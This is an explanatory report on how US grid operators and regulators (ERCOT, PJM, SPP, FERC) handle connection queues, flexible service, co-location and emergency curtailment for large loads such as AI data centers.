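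Texas is the clearest example. A company could join the queue by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. The same article reported that a process built for 40 to 50 projects faced 225 new requests. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025) put the queue at 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts in November 2025. By August 2026 the estimate was 474 gigawatts, according to Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026). About 140 gigawatts of the growth came in March 2026, when ERCOT added 137 submissions to its count, according to LLI Radar. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributed that surge to Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas.

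The table compares requests with each grid's highest recorded demand. The Oncor row and ERCOT's peak come from Nexithon Technologies. For AEP Ohio, the table uses the figures given earlier and the utility's 2023 peak.

| Area | Large-load requests | Peak demand | Requests as a multiple of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, August 2026 | 474 gigawatts | 91.1 gigawatts | 5.2 |
| Oncor, September 2026 | 312 gigawatts | 33.3 gigawatts | 9.4 |
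| AEP Ohio, before its tariff | 30 gigawatts | 4 gigawatts | 7.5 |
| AEP Ohio, after its tariff | 13 gigawatts | 4 gigawatts | 3.3 |

Very little of the load in ERCOT's queue is running. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reported 5.9 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, out of 445.8 in the queue, and LLI Radar reported 3.9 gigawatts for March. Both figures may overstate use at any one time, because ERCOT counts each site at the highest demand it has ever reached, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). Nexithon Technologies says 10 gigawatts are already energized in Oncor's area alone, but that probably means sites with permission to draw power, whether or not they draw it.

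Of the 445.8 gigawatts, 321 had no studies behind them in April, and AEP Ohio's list shrank by more than half once developers had to sign for 12 years. These facts are better evidence of speculative projects than the low share in operation, since many projects have start dates around 2030.

The comparison isn't possible for PJM because nobody adds up the requests its utilities receive. But some local forecasts have risen quickly. ComEd, the utility for northern Illinois, told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of new large loads by 2040, up 6 gigawatts from its forecast a year earlier, according to FERC.

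### Deposits, land and disclosure

Regulators have tried to make connection requests more expensive, starting with fees. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, charges a $10,000 application fee and asks for up to $325,000 in study deposits. FERC concluded that the deposits would discourage speculative requests, but they probably discourage only the least serious ones. For a 500-megawatt project, the fee and maximum deposits total $670 per megawatt, and at those rates a developer could apply in five places for under $2 million.

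Collateral that grows with the size of the request deters speculation better. Oncor holds $2.0 billion for the 45 gigawatts it has entered in ERCOT's first group study, or about $44,000 per megawatt. At that rate, five applications for 500 megawatts each would tie up about $110 million. The developer gets the money back if it builds, so collateral is cheaper than a fee, at least for companies that can borrow easily.

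Some operators ask for evidence instead of money, mainly proof that the developer controls a site. Site control is a useful test because land is specific to one place, but an option to buy a field can be cheap, so site control alone doesn't show that anyone will build there.

Disclosure rules target duplicate requests directly. PJM now requires utilities to ask their large customers whether they have applied elsewhere, and ERCOT has proposed a similar rule. These rules rely on honest answers, and they miss duplication among developers competing for the same tenant. If three developers at three sites all hope to sign the same AI company, each can truthfully say that it has made only one request, but at most one will fill its building.

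### Studying requests in batches

The other remedy is to study requests together. If the utility in the example studied all five at once, it would find that they need two new lines costing $600 million in total, or $120 million per request. It could then ask each applicant to post security for its share by a fixed date. If A, D and E dropped out, B and C would need one line, and the utility would have to redo one study instead of four. If all five posted security, the utility could divide the existing 600 megawatts among them, perhaps 120 each, while it built the lines.

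ERCOT is the first US grid operator to do this for large loads. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) approved its first group, called Batch Zero, on June 18, 2026. ERCOT (2026) said that studying projects one by one had become lengthy and repetitive. The process covers customers of 75 megawatts or more, and Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process* sets out how ERCOT planned to sort them:

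- Base load is running already, or has finished its studies and bought its equipment. It keeps its place without further study.
- Studied load has met some tests of commitment. ERCOT studies it and allocates whatever capacity is available.
- Everything else waits for a later batch.

The rules therefore favor projects that were already far along. Applications for the next batch open in summer 2027, and ERCOT doesn't expect to publish the transmission plan for Batch Zero until that fall.

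On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott added a further check by ordering an audit of the data centers in the process before any could advance. ERCOT then missed its August 7 deadline for sorting them. It issued conditional classifications on September 3, and developers had three business days to dispute them, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026).

In auditing its load queue, ERCOT asked developers about 465 loads and got answers covering about 177 gigawatts, nearly twice the grid's record peak, according to Nexithon Technologies. ERCOT sent 80 percent of the developers a second round of questions. Common problems were missing proof of site control, unclear ties between affiliated companies, and doubts about whether equipment orders were real or how much security developers had posted. Unclear ties matter because a developer can hide duplicate requests behind several company names.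 Utility Dive reported that ERCOT aims to file its report on December 10. Until then, nobody outside the process knows how many projects will pass.

Customers of 10 to 75 megawatts fall outside the batch. ERCOT sent 132 information requests about them in October because these loads could take up capacity it had already set aside for Batch Zero. The threshold gives a developer who can manage with 70 megawatts a good reason to request only 70.

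### The Energy Department's proposal and FERC's orders

FERC has long had standard rules for connecting large power plants but had left the connection of customers to states and utilities, according to Mondaq's *FERC Large Load Interconnection Preliminary Rulemaking*. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to set rules for connecting customers with loads above 20 megawatts. His proposal called for standard study deposits, joint studies of loads and power plants, and a requirement that new customers pay for all the grid upgrades they need. Wright wanted final action by April 30, 2026.

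Nearly 175 parties sent FERC more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026). PJM (2025) asked FERC to keep weighing the pros and cons of load queues before requiring grid operators to create them. In April FERC agreed that reform was urgent, but it didn't write a national rule. On June 18 it issued separate orders to the six grid operators it regulates, which are PJM, SPP and the operators of the Midwest, California, New England and New York (FERC, 2026). ERCOT isn't among them because wholesale sales within its grid don't count as interstate commerce.

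Each order gave the operator 60 days to show that its tariff was fair or to propose changes. FERC's findings were preliminary. It said PJM's tariff didn't clearly describe the process for studying service to a large load, which invites disputes and lets operating risks go unnoticed. It also said the tariff didn't define a large load, deter speculative or duplicate requests, or require utilities to consider cheaper alternatives to new lines, such as equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines, often within one to three years.

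Besides its 50-megawatt definition, FERC suggested fees and commitments that grow as a request advances. It wanted utilities to complete the study within 60 to 90 days. Large loads would provide live data on their power use and have equipment that lets PJM disconnect them remotely. To protect other customers, the utility or supplier serving the data center would guarantee a minimum payment toward the grid, backed by credit. PJM would have to publish searchable data on each large load and the upgrades it needs, which would start to fill the gap in the public record.

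### FERC and the states

FERC bases its claim to authority on its power over interstate transmission. A data center on high-voltage lines needs transmission service, which its utility usually arranges. The study determines which upgrades that service requires, and the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates. The study therefore directly affects rates that FERC sets, and FERC says its authority over the study is exclusive. It left states in charge of the terms of retail sales, who may sell to retail customers, and where the data center is built. It didn't decide who controls other aspects of a connection.

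State regulators had opposed the Energy Department's broader version as a federal expansion into a field they govern. Commissioner Judy Chang hoped the narrower orders would ease their concerns and invited them to say if they didn't. Her colleague David LaCerte warned that FERC could use its wider powers: "we will not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced."

Federal and state authority are hard to separate here, because the same study that sets a transmission rate also determines when a factory or data center can open. In October, FERC rejected PJM's plan to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. On this reading, FERC can tell PJM how to study a data center, but PJM can't use its tariff to decide which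 retail customers lose power first.

White & Case sees another weakness in FERC's case, which relies mostly on comments about a national rule when a court might want evidence about each operator.

### The replies of November 2026

FERC offered to pause the deadline for up to 90 days, which moved the main replies to November 16. Five operators filed plans (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). New York's operator is probably the one that did not file, since it had told FERC in July that it was aiming for March 2027, according to the law firm Day Pitney. Operators other than PJM focused on flexible loads, bring-your-own-capacity rules and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

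PJM proposed the biggest change, a process called Fast Energization that would study new power plants and new large loads together, in one year instead of two. Developers would get early results quickly, then face stricter commitments sooner than they do now, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). States would see which upgrades data centers had made necessary, so they could bill the data centers for them.

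Joint studies make sense physically because a data center can use power from a plant next door. If the two are studied separately, a 500-megawatt plant may need a line to carry its power away, and a 500-megawatt data center may need a line to bring power in. If they are studied together, they may not need either line.

The weakness of a joint process is its speed. FERC thought 60 to 90 days was reasonable for a large load, while PJM is offering a year. Utilities currently study many new loads themselves, outside PJM's queue, so a joint process could take longer for some data centers. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026) argues that PJM's "mega queue" would slow both new plants and new customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want connections quickly, but the objection doesn't depend on that interest, because a speculative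 data center can delay a real power plant if both are in one long queue.

The energy research group RMI says comments on the operators' plans are due around December 15 under FERC's schedule. PJM asked for 60 days of comments on its own plan and a ruling within 120 days, which would be by mid-March 2027.

### Faster lanes

SPP already has something close to what FERC wanted, and FERC cited it as a model. In January 2026 FERC approved a separate process in which SPP takes 90 days to study loads of at least 50 megawatts on high-voltage lines or 10 megawatts on lower-voltage ones. A data center can also arrange for a new power plant no more than two substations away, and SPP will fast-track its study of the plant if it will serve only that data center. In June FERC let SPP offer customers non-firm service, which SPP can cut when the grid is short of capacity, while they wait for lines or generation.

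PJM's fast-track review is for power plants. FERC approved it in June 2026, and PJM will accept up to 10 projects a year for two years. Each project must have its state's support. It must also have at least 250 megawatts of capacity and be able to run within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). PJM justified the fast track by citing an urgent need for new plants to keep the grid reliable and power affordable (Troutman Energy Report, 2026, *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track*).

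Twenty plants of the minimum size, 250 megawatts, would total 5,000 megawatts, less than the 6,831-megawatt shortfall in July's auction, though larger plants would add more. But faster studies help only projects that can get turbines and permits, and many projects that have finished PJM's studies still lack them. The consulting firm Grid Strategies argues that grid operators should let their recent queue reforms take effect before creating alternative queues. Its argument is stronger for wind, solar and batteries, which a 250-megawatt minimum tends to exclude, than for the large gas plants PJM probably wants.

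### May PJM turn a data center away?

A faster study doesn't help if there aren't enough power plants to serve the new load. In November 2025, PJM's market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may refuse transmission service to large loads it can't reliably serve. The monitor wanted a queue in which data centers would wait until enough capacity and transmission exist. It argued that PJM has a duty to serve every customer reliably and breaches that duty if it connects loads it can't supply.

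FERC rejected the monitor's complaint on March 23, 2026, as RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reported. Reliability standards require PJM to calculate how much capacity it needs and identify any shortage, but not to fix it, so the monitor hadn't shown that PJM would break a rule by connecting the data centers. FERC called the complaint procedurally inadequate and the issues "very important." It left open whether PJM has the authority to refuse to connect data centers.

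The request split the parties in an unusual way. Consumer advocates from five states backed the monitor, writing that PJM "can and must say 'no'" until supply catches up. Utilities, plant owners and the Data Center Coalition opposed the request, as did the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which thought it was vague and might intrude on the states. Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania agreed with the monitor's diagnosis but not with "rationing" connections, and preferred faster construction and data centers that can cut their power use. New Jersey's utility regulator argued that leaving the decision to each state wouldn't be enough, because one state's data centers raise costs across the region.

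New Jersey's argument is stronger. A state whose commission approves a data center gets the jobs and tax revenue, while customers in 12 other states and Washington, D.C. share the capacity cost. But the monitor's proposal doesn't remove the drawbacks of waiting for supply. If PJM makes data centers wait, some will build gas plants on their own land or go to another region, and others may give up.

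### Do hospitals, factories or homes come first?

None of these rules gives a hospital, factory or housing estate priority over a data center because of what it does. Most hospitals and housing estates are too small for the large-load process, so the local utility connects them through its ordinary process, which is usually simpler. FERC's large-load definition covers only commercial and industrial customers, and even if it covered homes, an estate would need about 18,000 of them to reach 50 megawatts at the peak use assumed in the earlier example.

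That helps them but doesn't guarantee a connection. If a data center has used the last spare capacity at a substation, a new housing estate nearby may have to wait for the next transformer like anyone else. Another worry in Texas is that if ERCOT reserves capacity for Batch Zero, little may be left for ordinary growth in smaller loads.

A factory above the threshold joins the same queue as the data centers. Industrial customers other than cryptocurrency miners account for only about 15 of the 312 gigawatts requested in Oncor's area.

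Federal law makes it hard to rank customers by usefulness, because it forbids undue preference. FERC allowed SPP to treat large loads separately because they strain the grid in particular ways, and that reason would apply equally to a steel mill with the same effect. During PJM's talks on large loads, one participant argued in a published comment that singling out one kind of customer for punitive treatment would fail FERC's standards (PJM, 2025). FERC's October ruling suggests the participant was right.

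States have more room to rank customers, and two have come close. AEP Ohio stopped connecting data centers, but not other customers, until Ohio approved its tariff. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) lists a pause on switching on large data centers and cryptocurrency sites but does not mention factories. Both pauses were temporary, and neither ranked the customers who could still connect. Regulators in some other countries have written priority lists that put essential services first. US operators rank projects mainly by how far along they are, how much money they have posted and sometimes whether they bring their own power.

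These tests don't mention AI, but they favor early applicants. A manufacturer that decides today to build a 100-megawatt plant near Dallas could probably post Oncor's collateral of about $4.4 million, but it would have to wait until summer 2027 to apply for ERCOT's next batch.

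## What can a data center offer to be connected sooner?

A developer who joins the queue late can still bargain for an earlier connection. In the earlier example, a 100-megawatt data center and 90,000 households shared a grid with 320 megawatts of plants and together needed 350 on the hottest evening. The developer could offer to use 30 megawatts less that evening, pay for 30 megawatts of new plants and some reserve, or install its own generators. Any of these would end the shortage, but each would leave the households with a different risk.

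A data center that accepts non-firm service loses some computing time. Households keep their power and nobody has to build a power plant, but households depend on the data center cutting its use when the grid operator tells it to. They still pay higher energy prices in the other hours when it runs.

A data center that pays for new supply spends more but gets firm service. Households are about as secure as before if the plant and the data center open together. If the data center opens in 2028 and the plant in 2031, households spend three summers on a grid that is short of supply.

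If the data center runs its own generators, it leaves the grid's power plants and lines to others most of the time. But if the generators fail, it may suddenly draw 100 megawatts from the grid, unless equipment at the connection prevents that. People who live nearby also breathe the generators' exhaust.

### Four kinds of service beside a power plant

Federal regulators have worked out the most detailed terms for co-location, where a data center sits beside a power plant, behind the plant's connection to the grid. Commissioner Chang wrote that large customers prefer this arrangement because PJM has been slow to connect new plants and loads.

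PJM's rules didn't say clearly how much grid service a data center had to buy if a neighboring power plant supplied it directly. In November 2024 FERC rejected a plan for Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant to increase its direct supply to a neighboring Amazon data center from 300 megawatts to 480. Three months later FERC opened a wider inquiry. Its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), which came out of that inquiry, found PJM's terms unreasonable and required PJM to offer a choice of services.

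Suppose a data center draws 900 megawatts, mostly from the power plant next door, and never needs more than 200 megawatts from the grid. *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes four options. The table applies them to this case.

| Service | What the data center gets from the grid | When PJM can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | Firm service for all 900 megawatts | Only in an emergency |
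| Interim non-firm service | The same, as far as the lines allow, until PJM finishes the upgrades and the service becomes firm | Before firm customers |
| Firm contract demand | A firm 200 megawatts and no more | Only in an emergency |
| Non-firm contract demand | Short-term bookings when the grid has room | Before firm customers |

PJM buys capacity for a firm contract customer only up to the reserved amount. At July's auction price, capacity for 900 megawatts costs about $107 million a year, and capacity for 200 megawatts costs about $24 million. A data center that reserves 200 megawatts instead of 900 saves about $83 million a year, but it has to drop to 200 megawatts whenever its own plant fails.

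The effect on other customers depends on whether the plant is new. The owner of a new 1,000-megawatt plant beside a 900-megawatt data center can request grid rights for only the remaining 100 megawatts, as JD Supra's *FERC's PJM Co-Location Order* explains, so the plant should need fewer upgrades. But if an existing plant diverts 900 megawatts to a data center, other customers lose as much supply as if a new 900-megawatt customer had joined the grid. FERC makes the plant's owner pay for any upgrades then needed to keep the grid reliable, but those upgrades don't replace the lost generation.

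### What FERC changed in June 2026

In June 2026, FERC reconsidered the order, mostly upheld it, and settled many of the terms. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) covers them in detail.

PJM wanted customers to reserve enough service to cover their whole demand, but FERC refused, and a customer may now reserve any amount of non-firm service, including none. Non-firm service must have a lower maximum price than firm service or come with discounts. FERC also opened the new services to customers who generate power behind their own meter but are not co-located.

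A customer that chooses firm contract service can't switch to non-firm for five years and has to give 42 months' notice. Otherwise a data center could buy firm service when capacity was cheap and drop it when the price rose, leaving others to pay for capacity that PJM had bought for it.

FERC didn't trust financial penalties to enforce the limits, so each customer must install equipment that physically holds its draw to the agreed level. A customer that fails to follow orders, or whose equipment malfunctions, loses access to these services after the second failure. PJM had proposed ending access after the first. Customers who take more power than they reserved also pay twice the firm rate, with larger penalties for repeat violations, and the money goes to customers who kept to their limits.

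FERC also limited an older way to avoid transmission costs. Since 2004, PJM customers had been able to subtract any amount of on-site generation from the demand on which they paid for transmission. The new limit is 50 megawatts per site, though projects with contracts in place by December 18, 2025 keep the old terms.

These rules don't settle what to charge a data center that reserves nothing from the grid, since it still relies on the grid to keep its equipment synchronized. Chang called for a minimum charge in December, but in June FERC found too little evidence to justify an extra charge. For now, other customers cover any of this cost that existing charges miss.

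The biggest limitation is the start date. PJM proposed to begin the services on June 1, 2029, because it needs to change its capacity market and software first. A service starting then would be of little use to a developer who wants to open in 2027. FERC urged PJM to consider an earlier date.

### SPP's conditional service

In June 2026, FERC let SPP offer a similar trade to data centers that aren't next to a power plant. This non-firm service, which the Troutman Energy Report lists as the Conditional High Impact Large Load proposal, covers customers waiting for either transmission lines or power plants. PJM's interim service is for customers waiting for transmission upgrades, so it doesn't address the shortage of power plants, which is PJM's larger problem after July's auction. PJM tried to deal with that shortage through a separate plan.

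### PJM's plan to connect data centers first and curtail them later

PJM began a fast-track review of its rules for large loads in 2025. In January 2026 its board settled on two linked offers, set out in a letter (PJM, 2026). If a data center volunteered to bring its own new generation, PJM would study the plant faster. Under an arrangement PJM called "connect and manage," a data center that brought none could still connect, but PJM would curtail it before other customers in a shortage.

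The plan became stricter over the summer, after a second auction in a row fell short. In late July the board considered a voluntary scheme for buying capacity but decided that it gave too little assurance of filling the shortfall, PJM (2026) explained. It ordered a filing with FERC instead, which PJM made on August 13. By then connect and manage had a new name, Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It would have worked in four steps:

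1. Utilities would report their large loads to a PJM registry. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, described a threshold of 50 megawatts and a start in June 2027.
2. Utilities and retail suppliers would bring new capacity at least equal to the combined peak of their new large loads, according to the American Public Power Association. A data center could bring its own supply or have PJM's backstop purchase cover its needs.
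3. New large loads without matching capacity would connect anyway, on interim service. PJM would cap the amount of this service for each area and year, as its PJM (2026) filing set out.
4. When supplies ran low, PJM would warn utilities to prepare, then tell each area how much to cut. Its share would depend on how much new large load it had without matching capacity.

Suppose one area has 1,000 megawatts of new data centers and 600 megawatts of new capacity, which leaves 400 megawatts unmatched. Another has 600 megawatts of data centers and no new capacity, so all 600 are unmatched. If PJM needs to cut 500 megawatts, the local utilities cut 200 in the first area and 300 in the second.

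The data centers would have given up some reliability, though Aton reported that the plan included payment for curtailment. Patel (2026), in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, placed the cuts within PJM's emergency procedures, so they wouldn't have been routine. Other customers would have benefited because plants serving the curtailed data centers could have supplied them during a shortage. They would also have benefited from PJM's related proposal to remove unmatched loads from the auction's demand curve, since PJM would have stopped buying capacity for those loads.

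The plan was a reasonable answer to a shortage that nobody can fix by 2028. Its main practical weakness was the matching rule, under which PJM would have locked in the credited value of a data center's new plant in the first year of the arrangement. If PJM later found that such plants deliver less in emergencies, other customers would have had to make up the difference.

### Why FERC rejected it

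When FERC turned down the market monitor's request in March, it said it expected a connect-and-manage filing, RTO Insider reported. But on October 9 it rejected the plan's interim service and bring-your-own-capacity rules. Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry newsletter, reported in *Strike Two* (2026) that FERC kept two small pieces. The registry was probably one of them, because Breslin (2026) reported in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* that PJM would still change how it tracks very large users.

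FERC's main reason was that the plan intruded on state authority over retail service. PJM's plan would have determined which retail customers utilities had to cut first, and would in effect have required the companies serving those customers to buy new generation. In June, Commissioner Lindsay See (2026) had stressed that FERC's power extends only to matters that states don't regulate.

The co-location services seem to avoid this problem because a customer or its utility chooses a type of transmission service, and FERC clearly regulates transmission. They are still fairly close to PJM's plan, since a data center cut under non-firm transmission service loses power just as it would have under that plan. The difference is that the customer or its utility chose the service, and that the grid is short of lines rather than power plants.

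FERC also said the plan appeared discriminatory, Howland reported. Suppose a steel mill and a data center each draw 100 megawatts, and the mill connected in 2020 and the data center in 2028. Neither has brought new capacity, and both add the same amount to the peak, but under the plan only the data center loses power. PJM can answer that new large loads caused the shortage, since data centers account for nearly all the forecast growth. That is a strong reason to charge data centers more but a weaker reason to cut their power first, because on a hot evening a megawatt of old demand strains the grid as much as a megawatt of new demand.

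FERC's decision leaves power cuts to data centers largely to the states, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. A state can approve a cheaper retail rate for data centers that accept cuts, or require utilities to offer one. If Maryland makes its data centers interruptible and Virginia doesn't, Virginia's customers also get a more secure power supply, but only Maryland's data centers have to accept cuts. Thirteen states and Washington, D.C. would have to make similar rules for the result to resemble PJM's plan.

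### What PJM did next

PJM went back to counting the new loads in its auction forecast. Its backstop purchase was also in doubt because FERC had suspended it for five months, according to the Troutman Energy Report. So in early October, the rules were unsettled both for bringing capacity and for buying it through PJM.

PJM kept working on non-firm service, this time in response to FERC's call for it. Christopher Pilong, who runs operations planning at PJM, told FERC's reliability conference on October 21 that data centers would have to respond to instructions as reliably as power plants do until supply catches up. "There is no other solution," he said, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). PJM's November plan for joint studies would help with new supply but wouldn't decide who cuts their power use before that supply arrives.

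### Selling different levels of reliability

Every firm customer in PJM pays for the same reliability standard of one day of shortages in ten years. PJM has raised the idea of selling different levels of reliability, so that a customer could pay less and accept more power cuts.

The 100-megawatt data center that shut down for the 50 worst hours of the year gave up 5,000 megawatt-hours. If that saved its $12 million in capacity costs, it would gain as long as each lost megawatt-hour cost it less than about $2,400. Suppose its chips cost $3 billion and last five years. It would have to earn at least $685 per megawatt-hour to pay for them, and it would still gain from shutting down unless it earned more than about 3.5 times that.

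By the same figures, PJM's energy price would have to reach about 14 times its 2025 average before an AI company saved money by switching off, so high prices alone won't make it use less power. An earlier connection is a much better incentive.

Under the equivalent deal, a household with a 2-kilowatt peak would save about $237 a year in return for 50 hours without power, mostly on the hottest evenings and coldest mornings. The households most tempted would probably be those least able to cope with an outage, which is a good reason to offer the choice only to large customers.

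### How much flexible demand would fit?

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, contains the best-known estimate of how much new load the grid could take if that load turned down at peak times. They reasoned that a grid built for a few extreme hours has room in all the others. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 areas that cover about 95 percent of the country's peak. To each area they added a constant new load, assuming it would turn down whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the area's past seasonal peak. They then increased the load until the energy it lost by turning down reached a chosen share of what it could have used in a year.

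| Energy the new load loses in a year | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Most of the cuts are partial. A loss of 0.25 percent over a year equals about 22 hours at full power. That loss is spread over 85 hours, so the new load loses about a quarter of its power on average during those hours.

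Spare capacity on the grid runs out faster than the averages suggest. Raising the new load from 76 to 98 gigawatts more than doubles the energy lost to cuts. Each megawatt added in that step causes an extra loss equal to about 120 hours a year at full power, and for the next 28 gigawatts it's about 240 hours. If everyone shares the cuts equally, data centers that join late impose most of this extra loss on those that signed up earlier expecting very little. A fair contract would have to limit how many customers can join, as PJM's annual cap on interim service might have done.

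The 76 gigawatts are also an upper estimate because the researchers, who described their work as a first-order estimate, didn't model limits on transmission lines. Those limits can be severe, as the study of Texas found when it placed the same new demand at Houston and at Childress.

The method also assumes that a grid can meet its past peak demand on any day. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, nearly a quarter of PJM's generating capacity failed while demand was well below the winter record. The Duke method would have counted room for more demand while PJM was issuing emergency orders. PJM had a milder version of the problem on October 12–14, 2026, when it had to use emergency procedures because unusually hot weather arrived while plants and lines were out of service for maintenance. Pilong told FERC that this wouldn't have happened two or three years ago. Data centers run around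 the clock, so they add demand in the normally quiet months when owners usually repair their equipment.

PJM has less room left than the national figure might lead readers to expect. Norris and colleagues estimate that it could take about 18 gigawatts of flexible data centers if they gave up 0.5 percent of their electricity use. Forecast data center demand in PJM rose by 13.5 gigawatts between the auctions for 2025/26 and 2028/29. If those data centers connect on firm service, the room for flexible ones shrinks by about as much, unless new plants open.

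The Duke estimate is good evidence that a few hours of flexibility could make room for a lot of demand, but it doesn't reliably show how many gigawatts a particular site could take.

### Can AI computing turn down on request?

In 2025 Emerald AI, which sells software that reduces data centers' power use when the grid is strained, ran a trial with Oracle, Nvidia and the research institute EPRI on 256 AI chips at a data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The software cut the cluster's power by 25 percent for three hours during high demand on the local grid. Before the trial, the team had sorted jobs by how much delay their users would accept. Some could not be slowed at all, while others could run up to 10, 25 or 50 percent slower. The software capped the chips' power or paused jobs within those limits.

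The trial's cut of a quarter of the load for three hours is close to the average cut in the Duke estimate, which is encouraging. But the trial used a selected mix of jobs on 256 chips, which draw well under a megawatt, so it doesn't show what would happen at a 500-megawatt site on the fourth day of a heat wave. In about a tenth of the hours in the Duke estimate, the new load would also have to give up more than half its power.

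PJM is working on larger tests with Emerald AI and several data centers, including an Nvidia site in Manassas, Virginia. In 2025, Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine-learning work when the utilities ask.

A data center can mostly delay work when nobody is waiting for the answer. Generating training data, testing models and processing large sets of documents can usually move to the night. Some customers' work can wait too, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold a half-price service to customers willing to wait up to 24 hours. Training a large model can also pause, because the software regularly saves its progress. But thousands of chips work in step on the same training run, so they all have to stop or slow together, and the company loses any work done since the last save.

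Chatbots and coding assistants have to respond right away, but a company with spare servers elsewhere can send their requests to another region. This works well when the problem is a local power line, and less well when a heat wave covers half the country. As more people use AI, these requests may take up a larger share of the chips, which could make data centers less flexible.

What a data center can offer also depends on who runs its computers. A company that runs its own models can choose which ones to slow down. A landlord that rents space to 20 businesses doesn't control their computers and has usually promised them uninterrupted power, so it can offer the grid little except its backup generators.

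Those generators can take over a lot of load. On July 22, 2026, about 3,900 megawatts of large loads in PJM's region switched to backup power after routine disturbances on the transmission lines. That's equal to more than half of July's capacity shortfall. But the switch was unplanned, and it caused voltage swings that worried PJM. To help the grid, loads would have to switch gradually and on request.

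Most backup generators also burn diesel, which limits how often they can do this. Under federal air rules, an engine permitted only for emergencies can run about 100 hours a year for testing and similar purposes, and the rules tightly restrict running it to relieve the grid. An operator who wants to run diesel generators more often generally needs a stricter permit and equipment to clean the exhaust.

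### Gas, batteries and fuel cells on site

Generating power on site lets the computers keep running during a cut in grid power, but the equipment is expensive. The IEA estimates that reliable on-site gas needs 30 to 70 percent spare capacity, so a 100-megawatt data center would need 130 to 170 megawatts of generators. At $2,500 per kilowatt, the price used earlier for gas plants, they would cost $325 million to $425 million before fuel. Buying capacity from the grid would cost about $12 million a year.

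A developer might still pay that cost to save time. If the $3 billion of chips from the earlier example have already arrived, each month without power wastes about $50 million of their useful life. A gas plant would cover its cost if it ended the wait seven to nine months sooner. But large turbines have long waiting lists, so developers in a hurry buy smaller turbines and engines, which usually burn more gas per megawatt-hour. The site also needs a gas pipeline with spare capacity.

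Pollution can delay or stop these projects. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and a plant running day and night generally needs an air permit. The AI company xAI brought portable gas turbines to its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, without permits, arguing that temporary units were exempt. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines, and the county's health department permitted 15 in July 2025. The company got its computers running quickly, and its neighbors had little say beforehand. A 100-megawatt data center running on gas all year emits roughly 300,000 to 440,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on the generators.

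Batteries produce no exhaust and fit best with non-firm service, where the data center expects a few brief cuts in grid power each year. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, a battery that can run a 100-megawatt data center for four hours costs about $100 million. That would cover a typical cut in the Duke estimate. Running the site through a three-day cold spell would take a $1.8 billion battery, so batteries can replace a grid connection only if something else can recharge them.

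Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen oxide, though they still emit carbon dioxide. A data center that uses them also doesn't have to wait for turbines. Bloom Energy, the largest supplier of fuel cells to data centers, promised in 2025 to power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days. Fuel cells are expensive to buy, and replacing the cells every few years adds to the cost.

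A developer can also leave the grid. FERC's co-location rules allow a power plant's owner to give up its grid connection and supply only the data center. Other customers then face no risk that the data center will suddenly need their power. If the plant already existed, though, those customers permanently lose its output. If it's new, it uses turbines that another plant could have used to serve the grid.

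## Who loses power first in a shortage?

A data center that has disconnected from the grid doesn't compete with other customers for power in an emergency, but one on firm service does, and it is often better protected than households. Homeowners who signed up for a demand response program cut back before the data center has to, and if that isn't enough, whole neighborhoods can lose power while the data center keeps running.

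### From warning to outage

On October 13, 2026, a day that was unusually warm but not extremely hot, PJM went through the first three steps of its emergency procedure (PJM, *Operations Update*, 2026). It forecast demand of 112,447 megawatts, a third below July's record of about 168,000. But about 61,000 megawatts of power plants were out of service, most of them for planned work, according to Souder's *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (2026).

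1. Up to five days ahead, PJM warns plant owners and neighboring grids that supply will be tight, and it recalls plants and lines from maintenance.
2. PJM calls on its demand response customers, who range from homeowners to large industrial plants.
3. PJM takes back power it was selling to its neighbors on a non-firm basis.
4. Grid operators and utilities ask the public to use less.
5. If the Energy Department has issued an emergency order, PJM can tell data centers and other large customers to switch to their backup generators.
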